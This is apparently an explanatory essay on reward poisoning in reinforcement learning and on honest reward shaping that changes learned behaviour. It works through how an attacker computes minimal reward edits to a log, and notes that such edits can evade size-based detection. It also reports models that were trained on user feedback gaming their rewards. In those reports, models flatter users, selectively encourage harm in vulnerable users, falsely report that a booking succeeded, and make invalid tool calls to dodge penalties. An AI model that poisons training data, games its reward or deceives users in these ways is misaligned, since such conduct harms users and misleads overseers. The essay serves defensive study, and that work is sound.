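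Ma and colleagues also proved that such an attack exists for every target policy, as long as the log contains every action in every state at least once. The attacker first chooses the values the learner should end up with, setting a margin ε for each target action and 0 for every other action. The recursion for action values then gives the rewards that produce them, which are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, these rewards are 0.01 and −0.09. A log containing only those two numbers would look absurd, so the attacker searches for the rewards closest to the original ones that still produce the target policy. This is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve exactly.

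The reward change an attack needs grows in proportion to the gap between the target policy and the best one, plus the margin. An attacker can estimate it in advance from the clean log. It also depends on which actions the log covers well. Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker can shift all rewards for the same action in the same state by the same amount without needing a larger total change, so attacking an action with few records takes little total change.

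In the example of the vague question, suppose the log contains 900 immediate answers and 100 chats in which the assistant asked first and then answered. To make answering immediately the best action by a margin of 0.1, the attack with the smallest total squared change raises each "answer now" reward by about 0.02, and lowers each "ask first" reward by 0.21 and each reward for the later answer by 0.19. Poor coverage therefore helps the attacker even when the log contains every action.

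In larger experiments, the changes were small compared with the rewards. Ma and colleagues measured both by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. In a grid world where the attacker wanted the agent to take a different route, the changes had a length of 2.64 and the original rewards 21.61. In a vehicle simulation with 400 logged steps, the original rewards had a length of 112.94, and changes with a length of 0.73 were enough to send the vehicle to a different destination. The typical change was about 0.04 per step, to rewards with a typical size of 5.6. An attacker who instead minimizes the sum of the changes' absolute values can concentrate them in a small fraction of the records, which Ma and colleagues say can be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

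An outside reader quoted in the NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2019) called its results "far from real applications" and asked for a justification of how realistic the scenario was. This is a fair objection to the experiments, which used simple victims. The feasibility proof covers a learner that can give every action in every state its own value, so it does not show that an attacker can do as much to a neural network.

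### The nearest reward that makes the target best

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* uses an attack model that fits in one line. The attacker knows the whole environment and picks the new reward function R that solves

minimize ‖R − R⁰‖ so that the target policy's return is at least ε higher than that of any other policy

Here R⁰ is the original reward function and ‖R − R⁰‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. Without the margin ε, the target could tie with another policy, and the learner might choose the other one. The conditions only need to compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single state, which keeps their number manageable. The calculation below omits the factor of 1 − γ by which the paper multiplies all returns.

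Suppose the competitor wants the assistant to answer vague questions immediately, with a margin of 0.1. On the original rewards, asking first is better by 0.3, so the attacker has to shift the comparison by 0.4. Raising the reward for "answer now" by some amount shifts it by that amount, and so does lowering the reward for "ask first". Lowering the reward for the later answer shifts it by only 0.9 times as much, because that reward comes one step later. The cheapest solution changes each reward in proportion to its influence:

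0.4 / (1² + 1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.142

The reward for "answer now" therefore rises by 0.142, the reward for "ask first" falls by 0.142, and the reward for the later answer falls by 0.9 × 0.142 = 0.128. Answering immediately then has a return of 0.742, while asking first has a return of −0.142 + 0.9 × 0.872, or about 0.642, so the learner answers immediately.

The table compares this attack with two others that reach the same margin, and with the harmless potential of 0.5 for the clear question.

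| Rewards | Answer now | Ask first | Answer the clear question | Largest change | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | none | Ask |
| Attack with the smallest Euclidean length | 0.742 | −0.142 | 0.872 | 0.142 | Answer |
| Attack with the smallest largest change | 0.738 | −0.138 | 0.862 | 0.138 | Answer |
| Attack with the smallest sum of changes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
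| Potential-based shaping | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ask |

The last of the three attacks is the 0.4 bonus that the impatient designer added at the start of this section. Without any calculation, the designer had found one of the smallest reward changes that would alter the policy.

The harmless shaping changes a single reward by more than any of the attacks does. Its changes have a combined Euclidean length of 0.67, against 0.24 for the nearest-reward attack. An owner who rejected every log with a reward more than 0.2 from its expected value would reject the harmless shaping and accept two of the attacks. The direction of the changes matters more than their size. The nearest-reward attack changes all three rewards in the direction that favors answering immediately. If the sizes were the same but the directions were random, the best action would change only one time in eight, when all three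 changes happened to favor answering immediately.

A strict enough limit on the size of reward changes protects the learner. For online Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker fails in the long run if no change exceeds (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap between the best and second-best action, which is 0.015 here. They also proved that an attack can succeed if changes can exceed (1 + γ)/2 times the target's largest shortfall, which is 0.285 here. For a learner that computes exact values from the three rewards in the example, the limit is about 0.103, between their two bounds. Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards with a wide gap between good and bad actions, which raises all of these limits.

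The form of the feedback can also limit the attacker. If a log records only 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for anything else, the average for "ask first" cannot fall to −0.142. The nearest attack within those limits changes the averages to about 0.821, 0 and 0.801. With 1,000 records of each kind of answer, the attacker must add 221 false thumbs-up to the immediate answers and delete 199 real ones from the later answers. The attack still works, but the attacker has to alter about a fifth of these records.

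### When an online attacker can succeed cheaply

Those calculations assume a table with a separate entry for every action. Larger learners represent situations by features, such as the length of a reply or the topic of a question, so changing one reward also changes many other estimates. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives an exact condition for when an attack on such a learner needs little change to the rewards in linear environments, where rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are weighted sums of features.

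The learner trains online for T episodes, and the attacker can change each reward as it arrives. The learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks toward zero as training goes on. An environment is attackable for a given target policy if the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in almost all episodes while changing the rewards by a total amount that grows more slowly than T. The average change per episode then shrinks toward zero.

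The test is a convex program that looks for altered reward weights with the largest possible margin ε, under three constraints:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's value must exceed that of any other action by at least ε.
- The rewards for the target policy's own actions must stay as they were.
- The altered weights must stay within a fixed size limit.

The second constraint reduces how often the attacker has to change rewards. The attacker changes them only when the learner departs from the target policy, and the learner does this less often as it comes to prefer that policy.

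The largest margin that satisfies all three constraints is ε*. The paper proves that the environment is attackable if and only if ε* is greater than 0. If ε* is negative, some other action always looks better than the target. If it is 0, the attacker can at best achieve a tie, which does not force the learner to choose the target. In both cases the paper calls the environment "intrinsically robust", because even a learner with no special defenses resists a limited attack.

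A simple case shows how features can provide this protection. Suppose a learner chooses between short, medium and long replies, and models the reward as a straight line in reply length. Long replies are best if the line slopes upward, and short ones are best if it slopes downward. No straight line makes medium replies strictly best, so ε* is 0 for an attacker who wants medium replies. An attacker who wants long replies only has to make the line slope upward. Robustness therefore depends on the attacker's target as well as the environment.

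The paper tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks. The attacker wanted a running robot to run backward, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. These tasks are not linear, so a separate program first learned a linear approximation of each. Different training runs gave different approximations, and the test classified some as vulnerable and others as robust. The experiments used 100 of each kind per task, with up to 20,000 episodes for each approximation.

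| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attacker reached the goal | Predicted robust: attacker failed to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

A second measure, whether the attacker's total changes leveled off over time, agreed with the prediction in all the vulnerable cases and in 92% to 95% of the robust ones. The prediction is good, but its errors are more often the dangerous kind, since the attack succeeded in up to 12% of the cases classified as robust. The classification of a task could also change with the approximation used, and the paper warns that its guarantee may not hold for the original task.

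### What carries over to a log

The theorem does not transfer directly to logged rewards, because the second constraint is specific to online learning. An online attacker who raises the rewards of the target action has to keep doing so for as long as the learner takes that action, whereas an attacker who edits a log has to change the rewards only once. A verdict of "intrinsically robust" can therefore mean only that an online attack would be hard to sustain, which does not protect logged data.

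Suppose valid rewards range from 0 to 1 and the target action earns 0. An online attacker who leaves the target's reward alone can lower the other rewards only to 0, so the target can at best tie with the other actions. An attacker who edits a log can instead raise the target's recorded rewards.

Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, studied a similar situation, in which a bandit learner starts from a log and then continues with genuine feedback. The attacker can add fake records with valid rewards to the log, but can do nothing after deployment. If the target's true average is close to the lowest possible reward, the attack on a standard learner that needs the fewest fake records uses about two-thirds of them to give the target high rewards and the rest to give the alternatives low ones. It needs many high-reward records for the target because genuine feedback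 gradually dilutes their effect. The total number of fake records needed grows more slowly than the number of rounds, rising a little over fourfold when the rounds increase eightfold.

The first constraint does carry over, because it concerns what the learner can represent. A learner that fits a straight line to reply length will not learn to prefer medium replies, no matter how an attacker changes the logged rewards. Ma and colleagues met the same limit in their vehicle experiment, where the learner could represent only costs of a particular quadratic form. The attacker therefore had to choose a target policy that was best for some cost of that form.

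## The outcome view: honest shaping that changes the goal

A designer who adds user reactions to the reward can accidentally make a different policy best, which is the kind of change an attacker has to search for. On the outcome view, the two cases belong together because the same policy gives users the same replies, whatever anyone intended.

The strongest argument for this view is that rewards from user feedback are seldom policy-invariant. In potential-based shaping, a later step cancels every bonus, but platforms do not cancel a thumbs-up. Many platforms also train on single replies, where the only potential-based term is −Φ(s), which is the same for every possible reply. But designers use feedback because it favors some replies over others, and any term that does this can change which reply is best, even when the users and the designer are sincere. Most practical uses of user feedback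 are therefore honest but non-invariant shaping.

### Watch time as a reward

Sometimes the designer wants to change the best policy. Kuaishou runs short-video apps in China with 400 million daily users. Its recommendation team describes a reward based on watch time in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). Raw watch time favors long videos, and the team corrects for this with a procedure it calls "Duration-Aware Reward Shaping":

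1. It sorts each user's past videos into buckets by length. The bucket number is the logarithm of the length, rounded down, so the buckets get wider as videos get longer. If the base is 2, one bucket holds videos of 32 to 64 seconds and the next holds videos of 64 to 128 seconds.
2. For each new video, it takes the user's past videos in the same bucket and calculates the share that the user watched for no longer than this one. This is the video's percentile.
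3. It ranks the videos in each training batch by percentile and gives the top quarter a score of +1.
4. A video that the user explicitly rejected, for example by tapping "dislike", gets −1 regardless of its watch time.
5. All other videos get 0 and have no influence on this stage of training.

Suppose a user watches 50 seconds of a one-minute clip, and watched 18 of 20 earlier clips in that bucket for 50 seconds or less, so the clip's percentile is 0.9. The same user then watches two minutes of a ten-minute video, which is less than they usually watch of videos that long, so its percentile is only 0.3. If the cutoff for the batch is 0.75, the clip gets +1 and the long video gets 0, whereas ranking by raw watch time would put the long video first.

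The procedure is meant to produce this reversal, so defining benign shaping by its form would exclude a reasonable correction. The reversal is also a problem for the outcome view, because the original reward is raw watch time, which Kuaishou's team considers biased. Someone has to choose a better measure before anyone can judge the outcome. The team chose the time users spend in the app and treated likes, comments and other measures as secondary.

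The team then compared two models trained with this reward against its previous system, OneRec-V1, on live users. One model learned only from videos that the company's older recommendation pipeline had chosen. The other also learned from videos that OneRec had recommended. Both used about the same number of training samples.

| Change from OneRec-V1 | Kuaishou, older pipeline only | Kuaishou, with OneRec's own samples | Kuaishou Lite, older pipeline only | Kuaishou Lite, with OneRec's own samples |
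|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Watch time | +1.05% | +0.65% | +0.40% | +0.10% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% | −2.23% | +0.58% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% | −4.86% | +5.07% |

With samples from the older pipeline only, users spent longer in the app but viewed fewer videos and wrote about 5% fewer comments. The reward doesn't count comments, so a model can reduce them without lowering its reward. With OneRec's own samples and the same formula, comments and views both increased. The effect therefore depended on the logged data as well as the formula, and the team could not have predicted it from its intentions or the reward function.

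The exact figures for comments need some caution. In a second test of the setting with OneRec's own samples, comments on the main app rose by only 0.9%, compared with 6.4% in the first, and the tables give no margins of error. The fall with older samples is more credible because it was almost the same on both apps.

That second test also compared the watch-time reward with a reward model that combines several objectives. The watch-time reward increased time in the app slightly more (0.30% against 0.27% on the main app), while the reward model increased comments by 15.5%. The team concluded that different reward definitions lead to different model preferences.

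In a further test, OneRec-V2 handled all requests from a small group of users. Comments on the main app rose by 29%, but views of "cold-start" videos, which are new and have little viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The two systems compared also differ in architecture, so the test does not show that the reward caused the fall. It does show that a system can improve on its owner's main measure while people who upload new videos lose a large part of their audience, so whether the outcome is good depends on whose interests are counted.

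### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues had good reasons for choosing hearts as a reward for Meta's chatbot. Users who left hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, and the correlation was weaker for thumbs-up. Their model of hearts also predicted how the rate of hearts would change across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. They then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

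| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 replies. But helpfulness fell, and the safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both trained versions. The tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

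The chatbot said goodbye more often because training rewarded hearts, which users often leave as honest feedback when they end a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes answered gibberish, or a plain "ok", with repeated farewells. Both trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question, such as an offer of further help.

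Han and colleagues allow for some hostile feedback, but they trace the goodbyes to ordinary users who tapped hearts to record their real reactions. The error came from treating a sign that a conversation had gone well as something to produce for its own sake. A prankster who wanted the chatbot to end conversations early could have pushed the model in the same direction by adding false hearts to farewells.

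Nie and colleagues, the team behind Meta's chat characters, saw the same habit with thumbs-up reactions. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so models trained to predict the reaction favored flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in the previous turn.

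These last two biases can change which reply scores highest, because a reply can affect what type of conversation the reward model detects. A model trained on such a reward might steer an ordinary request toward role-play because role-play usually gets better reactions. A bias that depends only on the conversation so far does not change the best reply, because it adds the same amount to every candidate, just as −Φ(s) does.

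The problem can persist even when the main reward comes from paid annotators' choices, as it did with the twelfth version of the chat characters. The reward model preferred that version's replies to those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, while successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. In the live test, a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chat model had exploited regions where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a rate above 65%, or a large gap between the user and tester figures, as a warning.

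The behavior can also persist after the reward is corrected. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly earn reward. Inspecting only the added reward would have revealed nothing wrong with it, yet the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this rise to the conversation histories used as prompts, whose style the model copied and amplified.

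### A thumbs signal in ChatGPT

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how an added term can weaken a reward that was working. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

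A small calculation shows how this can happen without a single false rating. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7. Users are sincere but like to hear that they are right, so their ratings average 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the designer adds the ratings with weight w, the totals are:

- candid reply: 0.8 + 0.5w
- flattering reply: 0.7 + 0.9w

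The flattering reply becomes the best one when w exceeds 0.25. An attacker who wanted a flattering model would have to overcome the same gap of 0.1 in the primary reward. Here, the users' honest preferences overcome it if the designer sets w high enough.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up was likely to do well. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

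OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had judged the behavior unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter statement, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the thumbs signal, so its account supports the view that the signal contributed but does not show how much.

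### Learning which users to mislead

In these cases, the side effects reached many users and were fairly easy to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when only a few users reward bad behavior. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, in conversations with simulated users. In each round, another language model rated the replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. The researchers trained Llama on these examples and then started the next round with new conversations, so the log was fixed only within a round.

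In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling, smoking or theft. The chatbot also saw a short profile of each user. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning these users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not require this cue.

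The other 98% of users would outweigh the gameable ones if the model had to treat everyone alike. Suppose an encouraging reply gets 1 from gameable users and 0 from everyone else, while a candid reply gets 0.3 from gameable users and 0.8 from everyone else.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02 |
| Be candid with everyone | 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.79 |
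| Encourage only gameable users | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.804 |

The model can tell the users apart, so the third policy is best. It raises the average rating by only 0.014, so anyone who judged the model by average ratings would see a slight improvement. The outcome view therefore needs a measure of harm to the users most at risk, in addition to the average of the logged rewards, because the users' ratings do not measure that harm.

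On standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original. Williams and colleagues compare what it learned to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a certain cue is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this one came from ordinary training on ratings.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The other remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In a scenario where a booking tool always failed and users could not see the error, the chatbot had learned to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by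 mentioning the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this subtler behavior.

Language models played the users in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues designed the scenarios so that manipulation would increase reward. They found similar behavior in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiments show that honest training can produce targeted manipulation, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens with real people.

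European law already includes a version of the outcome view. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the act's ban on manipulative techniques covers systems with "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. A company can break the rule without meaning to if its system causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. But the European Commission's guidelines make an exception if the manipulation was incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it.

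### What an honest designer can still do

The main reply to the outcome view is that, after something goes wrong, an honest designer can look for the bad reward term and has every reason to withdraw it, whereas an attacker has every reason to hide it.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give two examples from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Its coding model, Composer, learns from the reactions of real users, and the company can release an updated version every five hours. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. In one example, the team originally discarded records with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded record could not earn a negative reward. The team fixed this by keeping those records and counting them as failures.

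The second problem is the reverse of the vague question example. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too often, and the rate of edits began to fall steeply. The team noticed this in its monitoring data and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues describe each such exploit as essentially "a bug report".

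An attacker would have responded to each correction by making another change. Nobody was doing this to Cursor, so its corrections held unless the model found a new way around them.

Honest errors are also less targeted than an attacker's changes, because nobody has selected them for the harm they do. Many users share the same liking for flattery and farewells, so the errors are systematic and more data does not average them out. But training itself selects for whatever raises the reward. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, this was enough to find the few users whom the model could exploit, although the harm to them was a by-product.

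Withdrawing a bad term also requires a log that records it separately. If a platform stores the primary reward and the thumbs ratings in separate columns, it can remove the ratings and retrain from the same log. If it stores only the sum, the honest designer can't remove the ratings and is in no better position than the victim of an attack. Even with separate columns, the log may still contain conversations generated by the faulty model, and the emoji experiment suggests that a new model can pick up their style.

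Finally, a designer who can withdraw a term may not do so. OpenAI's testers had doubts before the launch, and the company overruled them. Kuaishou's team described the fall in views of cold-start videos as a critical challenge and left it for future work. But the team published the figures, which gives outsiders a chance to object, whereas an attacker who had caused the same fall would have tried to keep it out of the report.

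## Whether the form of the added reward reveals its purpose

An owner who has kept the original and altered rewards can recover F for every record by subtracting the original from the altered. This is often enough to recognize a term that cannot change the best policy, but not to recognize an attack, because the impatient designer's bonus and the competitor's smallest attack differ only by a harmless potential-based term.

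### Comparing two routes to the same end

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) apply the idea of a conservative force to reinforcement learning. Physicists call a force conservative if the energy needed to move between two points is the same on every path, just as a hiker gains the same height on every path from a valley to a summit. The potential Φ corresponds to height, and the return corresponds to the sum along a path. The shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which they call the gradient, corresponds to the change in height over one step. They define a reward term F as conservative if its discounted sum is the same along any two infinite paths from the same state, and prove that the conservative terms are exactly the potential-based terms with a bounded potential.

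Jenner and colleagues then ask when conservative terms are the only safe ones. Ng and colleagues proved that this is so when the designer knows nothing about the environment, so that any state might follow any other. A designer usually knows more, for example that a finished chat does not resume or that a robot does not jump across a room. Jenner and colleagues represent this knowledge as a graph, with the states as points and the possible steps as arrows. They call an added reward F optimality-preserving if adding it to any reward, in any environment that fits the graph, leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Conservative terms always have this property. They are the only terms that do if the graph has "distinguishing actions", which means that wherever two different next states are possible, the learner could have a separate action for reaching each.

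Suppose F has different sums along two routes. With distinguishing actions, some environment that fits the graph lets the learner choose between those routes with certainty. If the original reward in that environment is 0 everywhere, all policies are equally good. Adding F makes one route better than the other, so F is not safe. Without distinguishing actions, the learner may be unable to choose between the routes. For example, if an assistant can only open with a greeting, and users then reply in English or French, a bonus for French replies has different sums on the two routes but cannot change what the assistant should do.

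In the example of the vague question, the assistant chooses between answering and asking, so the condition holds. Jenner and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state that leads back to itself forever, and here the assistant earns nothing in that state. We therefore only need to add up F along the two routes, multiplying its value at the second step by 0.9.

| Added term | Sum if the assistant answers now | Sum if it asks, then answers | Gap |
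|---|---|---|---|
| Potential of 0.5 for the clear question | 0 | 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 0.2 for the vague question | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.2 for answering now | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bonus of 0.4 for answering now | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Nearest-reward attack | 0.142 | −0.142 − 0.9 × 0.128 = −0.258 (rounded) | 0.4 |
| Potential of 0.5 for ending after one reply | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

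The gap is the amount by which F changes the difference in return between the two policies. Asking was better by 0.3 under the original rewards, so a gap above 0.3 reverses the choice. With the bonus of 0.2, asking is still the best choice, but the bonus fails the check because it would change the best choice in some other environments with the same graph.

The last row shows an honest mistake, in which a final state is given a nonzero potential. If the end of the chat leads back to itself, a correct shaping term continues to apply there and adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 at every further step. Discounted to the start of the chat, those penalties total −0.45 and would exactly cancel the gain. A script that stops at the last recorded message omits them, so the gain remains.

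Longer conversations have too many complete routes to compare, but an owner can often compare short segments instead. Jenner and colleagues define a "diamond" as two two-step routes with the same start and end, and its "curl" as the difference between the routes' discounted sums of added reward. If any two steps from the same state can be followed by steps that lead to a shared state, a curl of 0 on every diamond proves that the added reward F is conservative. Suppose a travel assistant needs a budget and a date, in either order, and the designer adds 0.3 whenever it asks about the budget. Asking about the budget first gives a sum of 0.3, and asking about it second gives 0.27 after discounting. The curl is 0.03, so the bonus is not potential-based and slightly favors asking about the budget first.

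### One change in two disguises

The bonus of 0.4 and the nearest-reward attack have the same gap. A shaping potential of −0.258 for the vague question and −0.128 for the clear one turns the attack into the bonus.

| Record | Nearest-reward attack | Potential-based term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.142 | 0.258 | 0.4 |
| Ask first | −0.142 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Answer the clear question | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0 |

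Any method that ignores potential-based terms, as a test of form should, must therefore give the impatient designer and the competitor the same verdict.

Jenner and colleagues also show how to remove the harmless part of a reward, which is its potential-based term. They prove that every reward function is the sum of such a term and a unique "divergence-free" remainder. When all steps have equal weight, divergence-free means that the rewards on the steps leaving a state have the same sum as the discounted rewards on the steps entering it. The remainder has the smallest Euclidean length of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential-based shaping.

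The nearest-reward attack has no harmless, potential-based part to remove if the potential at the end of the chat stays at 0. Its two changes at the vague question, 0.142 and −0.142, add up to 0, and its change of −0.128 at the clear question equals 0.9 × −0.142. An attacker who wants the smallest change would leave out a potential-based part because it makes the change larger without affecting the comparison. An attacker with a looser budget might include one anyway, for instance to make a log look as though someone had only rewarded quick answers. A designer's bonus will usually contain a potential-based part by accident, as this one does, so the presence of such a part doesn't reveal motive either.

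### Distances that ignore harmless shaping

Owners of larger systems would want a single number for how far two reward functions differ in substance. Euclidean length is unsuitable because the harmless potential in the example changes the rewards by more than the attack does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, which first puts each reward into a canonical form. For a step from s to s', this form is

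C(R) = R(s, a, s') + average of [γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If a potential adds 1 to Φ(s), the reward for every step out of s falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s falls by 1 too, and subtracting that average restores the original number. The term for s' cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

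EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of steps and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes neither this distance nor the ranking of policies, but it would fail the route comparison. If a platform halves every reward in the example, F sums to −0.3 on one route and −0.45 on the other.

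In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between a reward given only at the goal and a rescaled and shaped version of it. The distance was 0, although the two rewards looked different. Another pair had a distance of 0.27, although both rewards had the same best policy when every move succeeded. One of these rewards had a steep penalty beside the path, so its best policy took a detour when the ground was slippery. Training a policy on each reward and comparing the results where every move succeeded would not have revealed this difference.

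The choice of steps usually matters little. When Gleave and colleagues compared learned rewards for a maze with the true one on three sets of steps, each distance varied by less than a factor of two and the ranking of the rewards stayed the same. The exception was Mirage, a reward they designed to make such methods fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with one of the learned rewards, which was trained by regression on correct labels.

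| | Distance on random moves | Distance on an expert's moves | Distance on a mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave −5.2. On an expert's moves, the estimated distance between Mirage and the true reward was the same as between the true reward and itself, because an expert almost never goes near the spot. The difference showed up only on the mixture. A log from a competent assistant resembles the expert's moves, so a reward model could be badly wrong about unusual replies and still pass a comparison on that log.

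Filling gaps in the log with imaginary steps is a poor remedy. EPIC's canonical form already averages over combinations of states that may never follow one another, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this requires evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) introduces a distance for samples that lack many steps. It averages over the observed steps and is still unaffected by potential-based shaping. This distance makes better use of an incomplete log, but it cannot supply rewards for steps that were never recorded.

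Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found a deeper problem with EPIC. A small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues proved grows with the length of the raw reward, and a large potential can inflate that length without putting anything more at stake. STARC distances take three steps:

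1. They remove potential-based shaping and also any shifting of reward between the possible results of one action that leaves its average unchanged. For example, a reward of 1 if the user replies, when half of users do, becomes 0.5 in every case.
2. They divide by the size of what is left, so that scale does not matter.
3. They measure the distance between the results.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that this distance bounds the worst possible loss from above and below, so any other distance with both bounds must agree with it up to constant factors.

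In the vague-question example, the only choice is how often to ask, so there are just two strict rankings of policies. The bonus of 0.2 keeps the original ranking and has a STARC distance of 0. The attack and the bonus of 0.4 both reverse it, which puts them at the maximum distance from the original reward. Unlike the route comparison, a STARC distance depends on the actual environment and the original reward, so a term that happens to be safe there passes. It also doesn't measure how narrowly a ranking changed.

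In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The STARC distance was harder to estimate from samples. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by random potential-based shaping. The correct distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. A reward with a second, false target scored 1.26, and a fully reversed reward scored 1.71. They attribute the error to a sum of absolute values, in which noise accumulates instead of cancelling out. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but a rejection threshold of 0.5 would have excluded the harmless shaping.

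### Taking harmless moves away from an adversary

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use canonical forms for defense. They start from an established approach in which the learner assumes that its reward may be wrong and prepares for the worst case:

maximize over policies π the minimum over rewards r̃ in U of J(π, r̃)

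Here J is the expected return and U is the set of rewards the learner considers possible, usually all those within some distance of the recorded one. During training, a simulated adversary searches U for the reward that gives the current policy the lowest expected return. Many rewards in U differ only by potential-based shaping, so part of this search is wasted. Liu and colleagues replace each group of rewards that differ only in this way with a single representative, and prove that every policy's worst case stays the same.

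The theorem holds because a reward and its representative give each policy the same return, so the lowest return over the whole set equals the lowest over the representatives. An attacker who gives up potential-based changes therefore loses no power over an exact learner.

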